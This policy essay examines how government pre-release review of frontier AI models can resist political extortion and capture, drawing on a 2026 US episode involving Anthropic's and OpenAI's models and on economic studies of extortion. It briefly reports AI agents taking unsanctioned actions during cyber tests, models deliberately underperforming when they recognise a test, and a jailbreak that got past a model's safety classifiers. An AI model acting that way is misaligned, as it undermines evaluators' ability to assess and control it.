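# Designing pre-release review of AI models that resists political extortion and capture by competitors

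## What pre-release review is and how it can be abused

Pre-release review is the testing or assessment of an AI model, by or for a government, before the public can use it. Governments aim it at frontier models, which are general-purpose models about as capable as the most advanced ones at the time. Few companies can build one. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, thought regulators could concentrate on five to ten firms worldwide. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading systems before and after launch. In the United States, a Commerce Department centre called CAISSI (CAISI until 2026) does similar work. In the European Union, the European Commission's AI Office enforces the AI Act on the makers of general-purpose models.

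A launch can be worth billions, so anyone who can delay one has leverage over the developer. Officials may want favours in return for a quick decision, and rival companies may want the review to drag on. A review regime has to resist both pressures and still catch dangerous models.

### What reviewers test for, and why before release

Most of the testing concerns misuse. AISI gives priority to chemical and biological weapons and to cyberattacks, and asks how much real help a model would give someone planning either. *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, published by NIST, the standards agency that houses the centre, lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples of the "demonstrable risks" CAISSI should focus on. Reviewers also attack the safeguards meant to make a model refuse such requests. AISI compared two models released six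 months apart and found that the safeguards on one took experts 40 times as much effort to break as those on the other, at least for some kinds of malicious request. It has still found a way past the safeguards of every system it has tested.

The other worry is loss of control, in which a model acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot easily stop it. Nobody can test for this directly, so AISI measures abilities a model would need first, such as copying itself to other machines or deliberately underperforming in a test, which researchers call sandbagging. There is some evidence for the concern. According to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*, AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by AI agents across 122 cyber test runs in late July 2026. Some agents reached real systems outside the test, but AISI identified no resulting harm.

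One reason to review models before release, even though far more evidence would come in afterwards, is that some releases are irreversible. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, nobody controls access to it, and The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* notes that users can then easily bypass the safeguards. Early review also gives defenders time to look for weak points in their own software before attackers have the same tool, and it happens while the developer can still change the product. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

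Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, points out that laboratories often use their most capable models internally well before release, so a review at the point of release cannot cover that use. Mehta also cites evidence that models can recognise a test and deliberately do badly in it. A clean result is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. This is a legitimate reason for a reviewer to ask for more time, but a dishonest reviewer can also use it as an excuse.

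### The ladder of powers

Reviewers differ more in how they can act on test results than in what they test. Their possible powers range roughly from mild to severe.

| Power | What the reviewer may do | What someone could misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Use the model before the public can | Trade secrets; early news of a launch |
| Testing | Run experiments on the model | The choice of tests and how long they take |
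| Publishing findings | Tell the public what the tests showed | The timing and tone of a damaging report |
| Asking for a delay | Request a wait, without legal force | The unstated cost of saying no |
| Imposing conditions | Allow release only with changes or limits | Conditions that have nothing to do with risk |
| Blocking | Forbid or postpone a release by law | The whole value of the launch |
| Recall | Order a released model off the market | Income from existing customers |

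In the United States, access and testing happen by agreement. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from May 2026, reports more than 40 completed evaluations, including some on unreleased models. Developers often provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so that evaluators can see what the model can do and not only what it refuses. The EU can compel access. Under *Article 92* of the AI Act, the European Commission may demand a connection to the model or even its source code, and may send in independent experts. Each demand must state its legal basis, reasons, deadline and the fine for refusing.

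Reviewers differ more in what they publish. AISI publishes incident reports and assessments, including a joint assessment with CAISI of the cyber abilities of the model Kimi K3. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the earlier American agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests. Publication matters for preventing abuse as well as for safety, because a delay is harder to justify when the published findings don't support it.

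Requests for delay sit in the middle of the ladder and cause many of the problems. Executive Order 14409, the US order of 2 June 2026 that set up a nominally voluntary review, asks companies to give the government 30 days with a new model. Later that month, the administration asked OpenAI to stagger the launch of GPT-5.6, as Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*.

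The remaining powers have legal force. Belfield describes how a scheme could start with companies sharing test results and grow until regulators authorise each deployment, sending models that fail to show acceptable safety back for more tests, more training or tighter limits on use. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, count three bills before the US Congress in December 2026 that would let the government block dangerous models. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before any advanced model was released. In the EU, the Commission can use *Article 93* (European Commission) to seek safety measures from a developer, or to have it restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, puts the maximum fine behind them at 3 per cent of worldwide turnover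 or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Developers do not need the Commission's permission to launch a model, so a regime can include recall powers without requiring approval before release.

Blocking power here means legal authority to forbid, delay or reverse a release, as distinct from authority to test and report. The distinction is much clearer in theory than in practice. Just Security, a legal-analysis site, argued that the administration could not lawfully have created mandatory licensing without a statute, and the order disclaims doing so. Yet the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the resulting framework voluntary in name only. Both can be right, because a government may hold a bypass power, meaning a separate legal power, such as export control, that can stop a release without going through the review. Asking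 what happens to a company that refuses helps place a reviewer on the ladder.

### Three ways to abuse it

Imagine a developer, Alder, two weeks from launching a model, and a rival, Birch, with a similar product already on sale.

Political extortion is threatening to refuse or delay approval to obtain something unrelated to the review's purpose. For example, after Alder's model has passed its tests, a minister's aide might call to say that the paperwork could take until spring, and mention in the same call how much the minister would like to see Alder's next data centre in her home district.

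In competitor capture, rivals of the reviewed company steer the reviewer's rules, staff or timing for commercial advantage. Birch lends two engineers to the panel that writes the tests, and they persuade it to require a trial that Birch has already completed and that Alder would need four months to prepare. Birch might also use strategic delay, lodging a complaint about Alder's model mainly to hold it up, whatever the merits. Even so, the new trial may be a good one, and the complaint may be true. Secrecy makes such abuse easier. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported in September that the American review rules were unpublished and that the companies that had read them were the big ones. This creates an opening for capture but doesn't prove that anyone has used it.

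In developer capture, by contrast, the reviewed company steers the reviewer towards leniency. Suppose Alder supplies the testing software and explains the odd results, and the lead evaluator hopes to work there next year. The evaluators find that the model gives usable advice on growing a pathogen, but the final report lists this as a matter for monitoring, and Alder launches on time. Of the three abuses, this is the one nobody involved has a reason to complain about, so the public may learn of it only after something goes wrong.

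### Extortion, bribery and honest demands

Whether a payment counts as bribery or extortion depends largely on who initiates it and what the payer gets. In bribery, the company typically approaches the official and pays for better than fair treatment. In extortion, the official threatens worse than fair treatment and the company pays to avoid it. *Bribery versus Extortion* (2018), a teaching module from the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), makes this distinction but acknowledges that it blurs when an official expects payment for something the job already requires. Pre-release review falls in this blurred area because a developer with a safe model is already owed a prompt answer, and an official may demand something for giving it.

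American criminal law does not require an explicit demand either. In *Evans v. United States*, a local official took $7,000 in cash from an undercover agent who wanted land rezoned. The appeals court held that passively accepting the benefit was enough for extortion, and the Supreme Court affirmed the conviction in 1992. But the statute concerns obtaining property, and a demand that a chatbot speak more kindly of the president does not easily fit that wording. Because such favours may be worth more to a politician than cash, a designer cannot leave the problem to prosecutors.

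When an official lets a company release a model only on some condition, the condition may be a legitimate safety demand or extortion. The difference is whether it is connected to the model's risk. The U.S. Supreme Court drew a similar line in *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987). The Nollans wanted to replace a small bungalow on the California coast with a three-bedroom house, and the state's coastal commission agreed on condition that they let the public walk across their strip of beach. The court accepted that the commission could restrict building to protect the public's view of the sea, so it could have imposed a height limit or even required a public viewing spot on the property. But giving people already on the beach a right of way did not protect that view. Without a link between the condition and the purpose of the restriction, the court wrote, quoting an earlier New Hampshire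 decision, the restriction becomes "an out-and-out plan of extortion."

The court in Nollan imagined a law against shouting fire in a crowded theatre that exempts anyone who pays $100 to the state. This law is milder than a flat ban but still indefensible, because the payment has nothing to do with preventing panic. Likewise, a reviewer's power to block a model outright does not justify an unrelated demand in exchange for approval. The commission had hardly singled out the Nollans, since it had attached similar conditions to 43 of 60 permits along the same stretch of coast. The court still ruled against it, which shows that even a routine demand can be extortion.

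*Nollan* is a case about land, and whether its rule binds a reviewer of AI models is a separate legal question, but its test works well enough for judging demands. Telling Alder to make its model refuse questions about pathogens passes, and so does limiting the first release to vetted customers. The demand for a data centre fails, as would a demand for a discount for government buyers. A request for early access so that agencies can repair their own systems before attackers get the model is harder to judge, because it bears on the risk but also gives the government a valuable product. The test cannot catch an official who makes a reasonable safety demand only of companies the government dislikes, or one who asks for nothing and leaves the review unfinished. Detecting these abuses requires comparing how companies are treated and tracking how long reviews take.

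### Why the remedies conflict

Giving the reviewer less power would reduce the opportunity for extortion, but it may also leave the reviewer unable to stop a dangerous model. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, prefers voluntary testing because it argues that a choke point built with good intentions will become a political tool for whichever administration inherits it. The Congressional Research Service notes that under voluntary testing, major developers may decline to take part, the definition of a covered model may be too narrow, and the review may be too short to find anything. Even a good review may lead nowhere, since, as Mehta stresses, discovering a risk is not the same as acting on it.

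Keeping the reviewer weak may not even prevent extortion. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, concludes that the informal American arrangement of 2026 is in some ways worse than formal licensing, and this carries some weight because Cato opposes pre-approval of AI models. Officials who use export controls in a private negotiation don't have to act on technical grounds, give public reasons or hear appeals, as a licensing agency must. This suggests that taking power away from the reviewer can shift leverage to people who work under fewer rules, and that the James Madison Institute's argument holds only if the government has no other way to stop a release.

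The other standard remedy is to make reviewers independent of politicians, but they would still depend on others, most likely the industry, which has the models and much of the expertise. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes an institute of roughly 100 people, some of whom came from technology companies. Christoph calls the AI Office's unit for the riskiest models small and the pool of qualified outside evaluators smaller still. CAISI's remit makes it industry's main point of contact in government and has it resist "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology, duties that are awkward to combine with finding fault in American models. None of this establishes that developers have captured any reviewer, and AISI's record of finding weaknesses in every system is evidence against it. But independence from politicians does nothing to limit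 industry's influence, and it removes some of the people who might notice it.

Smaller fixes also involve a tradeoff between preventing abuse and catching dangerous models. A strict deadline keeps officials from blocking a model by delaying their decision, but if silence counts as approval, the developer of a dangerous model has a reason to stall. Secret tests make it harder to train a model to pass, but they are also harder for outsiders to check for bias. A good design has to stop dangerous models without giving a politician a veto to trade for favors.

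What the United States did in 2026 is the closest thing to a test of these problems. After studying it, a designer first has to work out how much a delay would cost a developer, because that determines how much an official could extract and so how strong the protections need to be. The designer then has to decide how independent of politicians the reviewing body should be, and who should sit on it, vote and fund it. Recent US court rulings limit both choices, so the designer has to find out which protections are still legal there. The remaining choices are about procedure: how to use competitors' knowledge while keeping them out of the decision, what the reviewer may demand, who hears the developer's appeal, how long a review may last, and what happens to the release if the deadline passes without a decision. The designer can then test the whole proposal against officials who would sell a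 delay and against a model that should not be released.

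## What the United States did in 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US government forced frontier models off the market for the first time. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order that disclaimed any licensing scheme for such models. The models belonged to Anthropic, which had been in a dispute with the Pentagon since February, so judging the June decision depends partly on how much weight to give that dispute.

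### The Pentagon dispute

The Pentagon wanted a new contract that let it use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose", but Anthropic wanted exemptions for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. When the talks failed, the administration told every federal agency to stop using the company's models, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk". *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), which reconstructs the year's events from the accounts of more than half a dozen people involved, reports that the government had never done that to an American business. The designation bars the military from using Anthropic's models and contractors from using them in Pentagon work. Anthropic challenged it in court, and in August the Center for American Progress wrote that the administration was still fighting the case.

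The Pentagon can fairly argue that a supplier should not choose which lawful missions its product serves, but it has a harder time explaining why the National Security Agency (NSA) was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos Preview model anyway, as The Daily Signal relayed in April.

The hostility affected the testing centre too. In April the Commerce Department hired Collin Burns to run CAISI and pushed him out within days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, citing the Washington Post, says this happened because the White House realised Burns had worked for Anthropic. The White House may have had a legitimate concern about a director testing the company he had just left, but it could have addressed that by having him stand aside from tests of Anthropic's models.

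### Executive Order 14409

Mythos also prompted the order. The model could find unknown flaws in software and combine them into working attacks, so in April Anthropic gave it only to 12 American companies, and then to about 40 more, to let them repair their systems first. Anthropic called this programme Glasswing.

Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but cancelled the signing, reportedly after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and technology executives (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The Washington Times (2026) cited reports that OpenAI supported the order and that its opponents included Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, who both run companies that compete with Anthropic and OpenAI. The version Trump signed on 2 June cut the review window from 90 days to 30, which a commentator quoted in *Trump signs executive order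 for AI testing prior to frontier* considered the only major change. Companies had feared that the longer window would delay products and keep them from sharing models with allied countries' testers. These objections are reasonable, but the people who raised them had a financial interest in the outcome.

The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up the review in three steps:

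1. The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered", using a classified benchmark of their hacking ability.
2. The developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
3. The government and the developer together select the partners who get early access.

The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone grow a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify. The 30-day period ends when the model is released to partners, which may be well before the public launch.

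Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. This is weaker than a ban, because section 5(a) preserves all the powers agencies already have under other laws, including export control. Under section 5(c), the order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer could not sue if the 30 days became 60.

### The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 directive

On 9 June, Anthropic launched Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for a small group of Glasswing partners. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share one underlying model, and Fable's stronger safeguards make it fit for general use. The most important safeguards are classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking.

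The launch came a week after the order, before the government had designed its voluntary framework, but American officials had already seen the model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company spent weeks testing the safeguards with the US government, Britain's AISI and private groups, and nobody found a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities.

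Researchers at Amazon found a narrower one, and Amazon told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a scheduled call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the response to Mythos because of the danger to banks. Jassy told Bessent that day, adding that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every lab's frontier models. Herrera and Nolan heard this from two people familiar with Amazon, so it may well be the version Amazon prefers.

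Amazon builds its own AI models, but it had also invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and sold access to Anthropic's models through its cloud business. A ban would hurt a competitor that was also one of Amazon's largest investments. Nobody has shown what Jassy wanted, or that he expected export controls to follow.

On Friday the administration told Anthropic to fix the bypass or withdraw the models. According to a person familiar with Anthropic, the Commerce Department set a 90-minute deadline, and the company had no earlier indication that officials considered Fable a national security threat. At 5:21 pm Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model. The requirement covered foreign nationals living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.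 The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so to comply with the export rule it had switched both models off for everyone by 10 pm.

News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carried Bloomberg's account, reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and cited laws on civilian technology with intelligence uses, but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. The Commerce Department often sends companies private letters of this kind, mostly about chip exports to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law required none (S&P Global, 2026).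 A single department could therefore act within a day of a phone call, without other agencies checking its reasoning.

### How good were the government's reasons?

The technical dispute is about what the bypass proved. Amazon's researchers got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic says weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. It also gave the exploit task to eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5, and all eight completed it, so by that measure the bypass gave attackers no new capability.

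A cautious official could accept all of this and still worry about the next bypass. Only the safeguards kept the public from using Fable's underlying Mythos-level abilities, and if researchers could get past them within days of launch, a later technique might expose something worse. Anthropic responds that it sets its classifiers to block many harmless requests as a safety margin, and that the Amazon technique only got through requests within that margin. That seems a good answer for the Amazon technique, but it is less reassuring about future ones, since Anthropic itself expects someone to find a universal jailbreak eventually.

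Officials also had concerns that predated the bypass. Herrera and Nolan, drawing on the Washington Post, describe a quarrel over who could use the earlier Mythos model. The administration approved Anthropic's list of 111 trusted organisations, many of them overseas. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. Some news outlets identified the company as SK Telecom, which denies any basis for linking it with China. A person close to Anthropic says that it quickly cut off a global telecommunications company when the government asked. The NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

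This makes the directive look less like a pretext, because a security agency wanted controls for reasons unrelated to the Pentagon contract. It also makes the official explanation look less complete. If the real problem was Anthropic's choice of foreign customers, a better classifier would not solve it, and officials could have restricted Mythos without restricting Fable.

The government did not impose similar controls on the other models that could reproduce Amazon's results, and Just Security found it unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic. Possible reasons include Fable's greater underlying ability and dislike of the company.

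### What Anthropic gave to get the controls lifted

Anthropic's engineers were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but two days later the talks were deadlocked. According to press accounts, officials were insisting on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many AI security experts think no developer can yet build. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable was available again the next day.

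By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but it also flags more harmless coding requests. Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. If CAISI did find the old safeguards that strong, the case for an emergency ban is weaker, but the claim comes from Anthropic.

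The company published four commitments:

- It will give designated government partners expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, with its own staff on hand to help.
- It will tell the government quickly about serious jailbreaks, and show it reports on malicious use before publication.
- It will set up teams to work on shared government priorities and provide "a significant compute allocation" for government testing and research.
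- It will work towards a voluntary standard for the whole industry.

These commitments mostly pass the *Nollan* test, which requires that a condition serve the purpose of the restriction. The one involving computing power is the most doubtful, because computing power is valuable and "research" could be interpreted broadly. Even so, Anthropic described the commitments as a mix of existing work and its own new proposals, and there is no public record of who first suggested each one.

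Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters saw the letter in which Lutnick lifted the controls. He wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. He also reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement "should circumstances change" or should Anthropic break its commitments. The first condition is more troubling than what Anthropic agreed to do, because it could cover almost anything and so gives Anthropic a reason to keep officials happy long after the bypass stops mattering.

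### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI's case began before Anthropic's had ended. OpenAI showed the government GPT-5.6 before launch and, on 26 June, released it only to a small group of partners. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* says the government had asked for this. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that the group included about 20 organisations, all approved by the government. The Information reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff in a memo that the government would be "approving access customer by customer".

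Much as with Anthropic, the stated worry was that foreign militaries or intelligence services could use the model to find flaws in software. DW reported that OpenAI agreed to the delay but did not want such a process to become the long-term default. CAISI ran further tests while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI launched the model publicly on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

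Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) described this as a "green light". A White House official objected that the government neither requires nor grants such permission, and that companies alone decide when to release. That is formally correct, but OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose its two best models after a 90-minute warning, and few companies would feel free to refuse a request in those circumstances.

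The episode is some evidence that officials were not only out to punish Anthropic, because they also held back OpenAI, with which they were on better terms. But they were gentler with OpenAI, which got a request before launch and kept some customers throughout. Anthropic got an order after launch and lost all its customers for two weeks. Some of that difference may reflect OpenAI's willingness to wait.

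### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the voluntary framework by the order's deadline of 1 August but did not publish it. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified but the framework was not. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Smaller and open-source developers were mostly left out of the briefings that followed, according to Stan.

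Keeping the benchmarks secret makes them harder to game, but that does not justify hiding the timetable, the reasons for a delay or the name of whoever decides.

*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the policy who said it would not apply to open-weight models. These models were less capable than the best closed ones at the time, but nobody can withdraw them after release. The exemption helps open developers, whom the secrecy disadvantages, so it is hard to say that any one group of companies has captured the framework.

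In September, more than 25 organisations from left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, arguing that secrecy entrenches the biggest labs. The same month, Hale (2026) reported in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* that federal agencies had been sued amid allegations that the framework could be hiding corruption. It was still secret on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

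That last question matters for safety because AISI, which helped test Fable before its launch, could lose testing time. The order puts American officials ahead of "other trusted partners". If that phrase includes AISI, British testers must wait until the Americans have finished, and a developer in a hurry may give them very little time.

### Who was in charge

Under the order, the NSA's director decides which models are covered. The Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security lead on the framework, and the Commerce Department is only consulted. But in June, Commerce Secretary Lutnick stopped a release after Treasury Secretary Bessent took a call. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) describes influence passing between individuals. Lutnick had reportedly been out of favour until the Anthropic affair restored his standing. Sean Cairncross, the National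 Cyber Director, thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross lacked urgency. A company trying to learn its position would have had to follow these disputes as closely as the rules.

CAISI, the body with the technical staff, was struggling. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and NIST's director took over as acting head. In November, an Associated Press investigation, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), found that the centre, by then renamed CAISSI, still had no permanent leader. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and it had stopped publishing its research.

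Two former officials also told the AP that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear this could lead to altered or muted findings. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. The article does not name the former officials or give an example of a changed finding. But the public would be unlikely to notice a change, because the centre no longer publishes its reports.

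### What is documented, inferred and unknown

| Claim | Standing | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The government can stop a release without using the voluntary review | Documented | Lutnick's letter and the withdrawal of both models |
| OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 because officials asked | Documented | OpenAI's own statement |
| Centre staff report informally to the White House | Reported, unconfirmed | Two anonymous former officials |
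| The June directive was retaliation against Anthropic | Inferred | Earlier hostility and unequal treatment, but the NSA had separate concerns |
| Amazon meant to damage a competitor | Speculation | It also stood to lose as an investor |
| What the framework requires | Unknown | The White House has not published it |
| Officials have altered a test result | Unknown | No known example, and no published reports to check |

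No public evidence shows that officials demanded anything unrelated to security in return for allowing a model's release. Even the Center for American Progress, a harsh critic, describes only hypothetical abuses, such as secret demands about what a model may say, or early access for one political party before an election. It accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

The closest case is the Pentagon dispute, in which the government penalised a company for refusing contract terms. But the penalty there was the loss of government business, and none of the reported conditions for restoring Fable concerned military use. The Pentagon dispute shows that this administration will use a security label against a company in a commercial dispute. We can only guess whether it did so again in June. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* concluded that it was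 hard to tell whether safety or dislike motivated the move.

The lack of evidence of an improper demand offers little reassurance, because such a demand would most likely have been made in a phone call or a private meeting. The secrecy also hurts honest officials. If Lutnick acted only on the NSA's warnings, he has published nothing that would let him prove it.

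## Estimate what a delay is worth and what officials could extract

A designer can estimate how tempting the sale of an approval would be by working out what a developer would lose from a delay, and so what it might give up to avoid one. This estimate can be made whether or not American officials sold an approval in 2026.

### How a threat becomes a payment

The American law professor Fred McChesney argued that many companies that pay politicians are paying to be left alone. A politician threatens a company with a new cost, then drops the threat when the company pays. McChesney called this rent extraction. People usually assume instead that the company is buying a favour, such as a tariff on foreign competitors.

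McChesney (2002), in *“Pay to Play” Politics Examined, with Lessons for Campaign-Finance Reform*, describes a proposed $1 tax on a six-pack of beer. The tax would raise the price, reduce sales and cut brewers' profits, so brewers would pay legislators anything up to the lost profit to drop it. Tax revenue would go to the treasury, while contributions made in return for dropping the tax would go to the legislators' own campaigns, so a legislator may gain more if the bill fails. In Illinois, such a bill was known as a "fetcher" because it fetched contributions.

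Brewers also need the profit they protect this way to pay for their breweries, and McChesney warns that companies will not make such investments if they expect to lose the return. This applies strongly to frontier models, because a developer spends heavily on training before a reviewer sees the model and before it can sell anything.

The theory also suggests that politicians would target frontier developers, who are few and therefore much easier to approach than a large group. McChesney points out that politicians could not easily extort money from 285 million Americans by threatening each with a $1 tax, because collecting the payments would cost too much.

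Officials could extract favours as well as money. McChesney expects that limits on donations would lead companies to offer other favours, such as endorsing a politician, keeping a plant open in her district or staying silent about a bill they dislike. An AI developer could also offer to change its model. Loesel (2026) worries in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* that officials who now ask for guardrails against cyber weapons might later ask why a model disagrees with federal policy. In China, regulators turned a light registration scheme into licensing by withholding approval until they were satisfied with a model's ideology. American courts and newspapers make it harder for officials to do this openly, but they offer less protection against private requests.

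One weakness of McChesney's theory is that the politician who makes a threat may not be the one who gets paid. When Representative Jim Leach of Iowa proposed a bill to reduce speculation in financial futures, an Illinois representative who had received $24,500 from the industry was among the first to defend the traders. It is hard to see what Leach gained. Much of McChesney's evidence is stories like this, and some of the bills may have been sincere. But the question of who gets paid matters less for model review, because the same official can delay a launch and ask for the favour.

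### Why several offices cost more than one

Shleifer and Vishny (1993) argue in *Corruption* that corruption is especially high where a weak government does not control its own agencies. If a company needs approval from several independent offices, each corrupt office sets its own bribe and ignores the business that bribe drives away from the others.

Suppose, for illustration, that many developers want to launch products and that the value of a launch is spread evenly among them from nothing to $100 million. A single corrupt office would make the most money by charging $50 million, and half the developers would pay. If two offices both had to approve, each would charge about $33 million, so a launch would cost about $67 million and only a third of the developers would go ahead. With four offices, the total price would be $80 million and only a fifth would launch. The four offices would extract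 more from each developer that paid but collect less overall than the single office, because fewer developers would pay.

Olken and Barron (2009), in *The Simple Economics of Extortion*, tested this theory on Indonesian roads. Their surveyors rode with truck drivers on 304 trips to and from the province of Aceh and observed more than 6,000 illegal payments to police, soldiers and weigh station attendants. Under a peace agreement, the government was withdrawing more than 30,000 soldiers and police from Aceh, which left many checkpoints there without staff. Officers in neighbouring North Sumatra, where there were no withdrawals, then charged more. When the number of checkpoints on a route fell by 10 per cent, the average payment in North Sumatra rose by roughly 5 to 8 per cent. If officers everywhere had responded in the same way, a 10 per cent cut in checkpoints would have reduced drivers'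 total payments by only about 3 to 5 per cent. Removing one office therefore saves companies less than that office was collecting, because the remaining offices charge more.

Officers also charged more for trucks that were newer or carried valuable cargo, and officers near the end of a route took more than officers near the start. A developer a week from launch is in a similar position to a driver near his destination, so the last office to approve a model may have the most leverage.

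Weaker evidence comes from the political scientist Timothy Frye, who surveyed about 250 shopkeepers in Russia and Poland in the late 1990s. Opening a shop meant visiting 6.6 offices on average in Moscow and 4.3 in Warsaw, and Moscow's shopkeepers thought bribery was more common than Warsaw's did. The two cities differ in many other ways, but Frye found the same pattern when he compared two Russian cities, Ulyanovsk and Smolensk.

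Where several departments share the review, as in the American framework, giving only one of them the power to refuse would reduce the opportunities for extortion, but nobody might then correct that department when it misses a danger. One compromise is to require the other departments to advise in writing. Letting any one of several offices approve a model would make extortion harder still, because a developer could turn to another office, but the developer of a dangerous model would look for the most lenient one.

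### An illustrative calculation

Suppose, for illustration, that a model would bring in $20 billion a year, of which 60 per cent would be left after the cost of running it. The developer would then earn $12 billion a year, or about $33 million a day, so a 30-day delay would cost it about $986 million.

Suppose an official will not approve the model without an unrelated favour. The developer is sure it would win an appeal, but the appeal would take 60 days, during which it could not sell the model. Contesting the refusal would cost it about $1.97 billion, so it saves money by granting any favour that costs less than that. If the appeal took only 14 days, it would save money only by granting favours that cost less than about $460 million.

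But the developer might not be sure of winning. If it sees a one-in-four chance of losing, and expects a loss to keep the model off the market for another 180 days, the expected delay grows by 45 days.

| Days until a ruling | Cost of contesting, if sure to win | Cost of contesting, with a one-in-four chance of losing |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | $460 million | $1.94 billion |
| 30 | $986 million | $2.47 billion |
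| 60 | $1.97 billion | $3.45 billion |

With that much uncertainty about the outcome, a 14-day appeal leaves the developer almost as exposed as a 60-day appeal it is sure to win. Clear rules about when a reviewer may refuse a model can therefore matter as much as a fast appeal.

These figures are upper limits, and the actual price of an approval could be much lower. Making a chatbot more polite about a minister might cost a developer $5 million and be worth far more to the minister. The developer would still gain by agreeing if it stood to lose $460 million instead of $1.97 billion, so a faster appeal would not prevent this kind of deal. Preventing it would require rules on what the reviewer may ask for.

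The calculation also applies to capture of the reviewer by developers. A developer whose model should be refused has just as much money at stake, and might spend some of it on influencing the reviewer.

### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation exaggerates some losses. Many customers would keep paying for the developer's previous model, and some would buy the new one a month later. A new model would also take time to reach sales of $20 billion a year.

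But it also omits some large costs, starting with the developer's lost lead time over its rivals. If rivals are three months behind, a 30-day delay uses up a third of the time in which the developer can sell the best model. Business customers who sign with a rival during the delay may stay for years. A rival might therefore find it worth paying lawyers to prolong a review.

A pending share sale could matter even more. A company planning to sell $40 billion of new shares would raise $2 billion less if doubts about its next model lowered the price by 5 per cent. It might postpone the sale, but if it needs the money for training, an official who knows the sale date has extra leverage.

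Fear of later retaliation is the hardest cost to estimate, because the developer will have to bring its next models to the same government. If it expects an appeal now to delay each of its next three models by an extra 30 days, and those models are equally valuable, appealing costs almost $3 billion more. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, argues that the government can retaliate against an AI company whenever it has a suitable legal tool. The Fable directive made fear of retaliation more reasonable, whatever the directive's motive. But a company that gives in once may expect officials to ask again, which is a reason to refuse the first time.

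### Tariff exemptions and political donations

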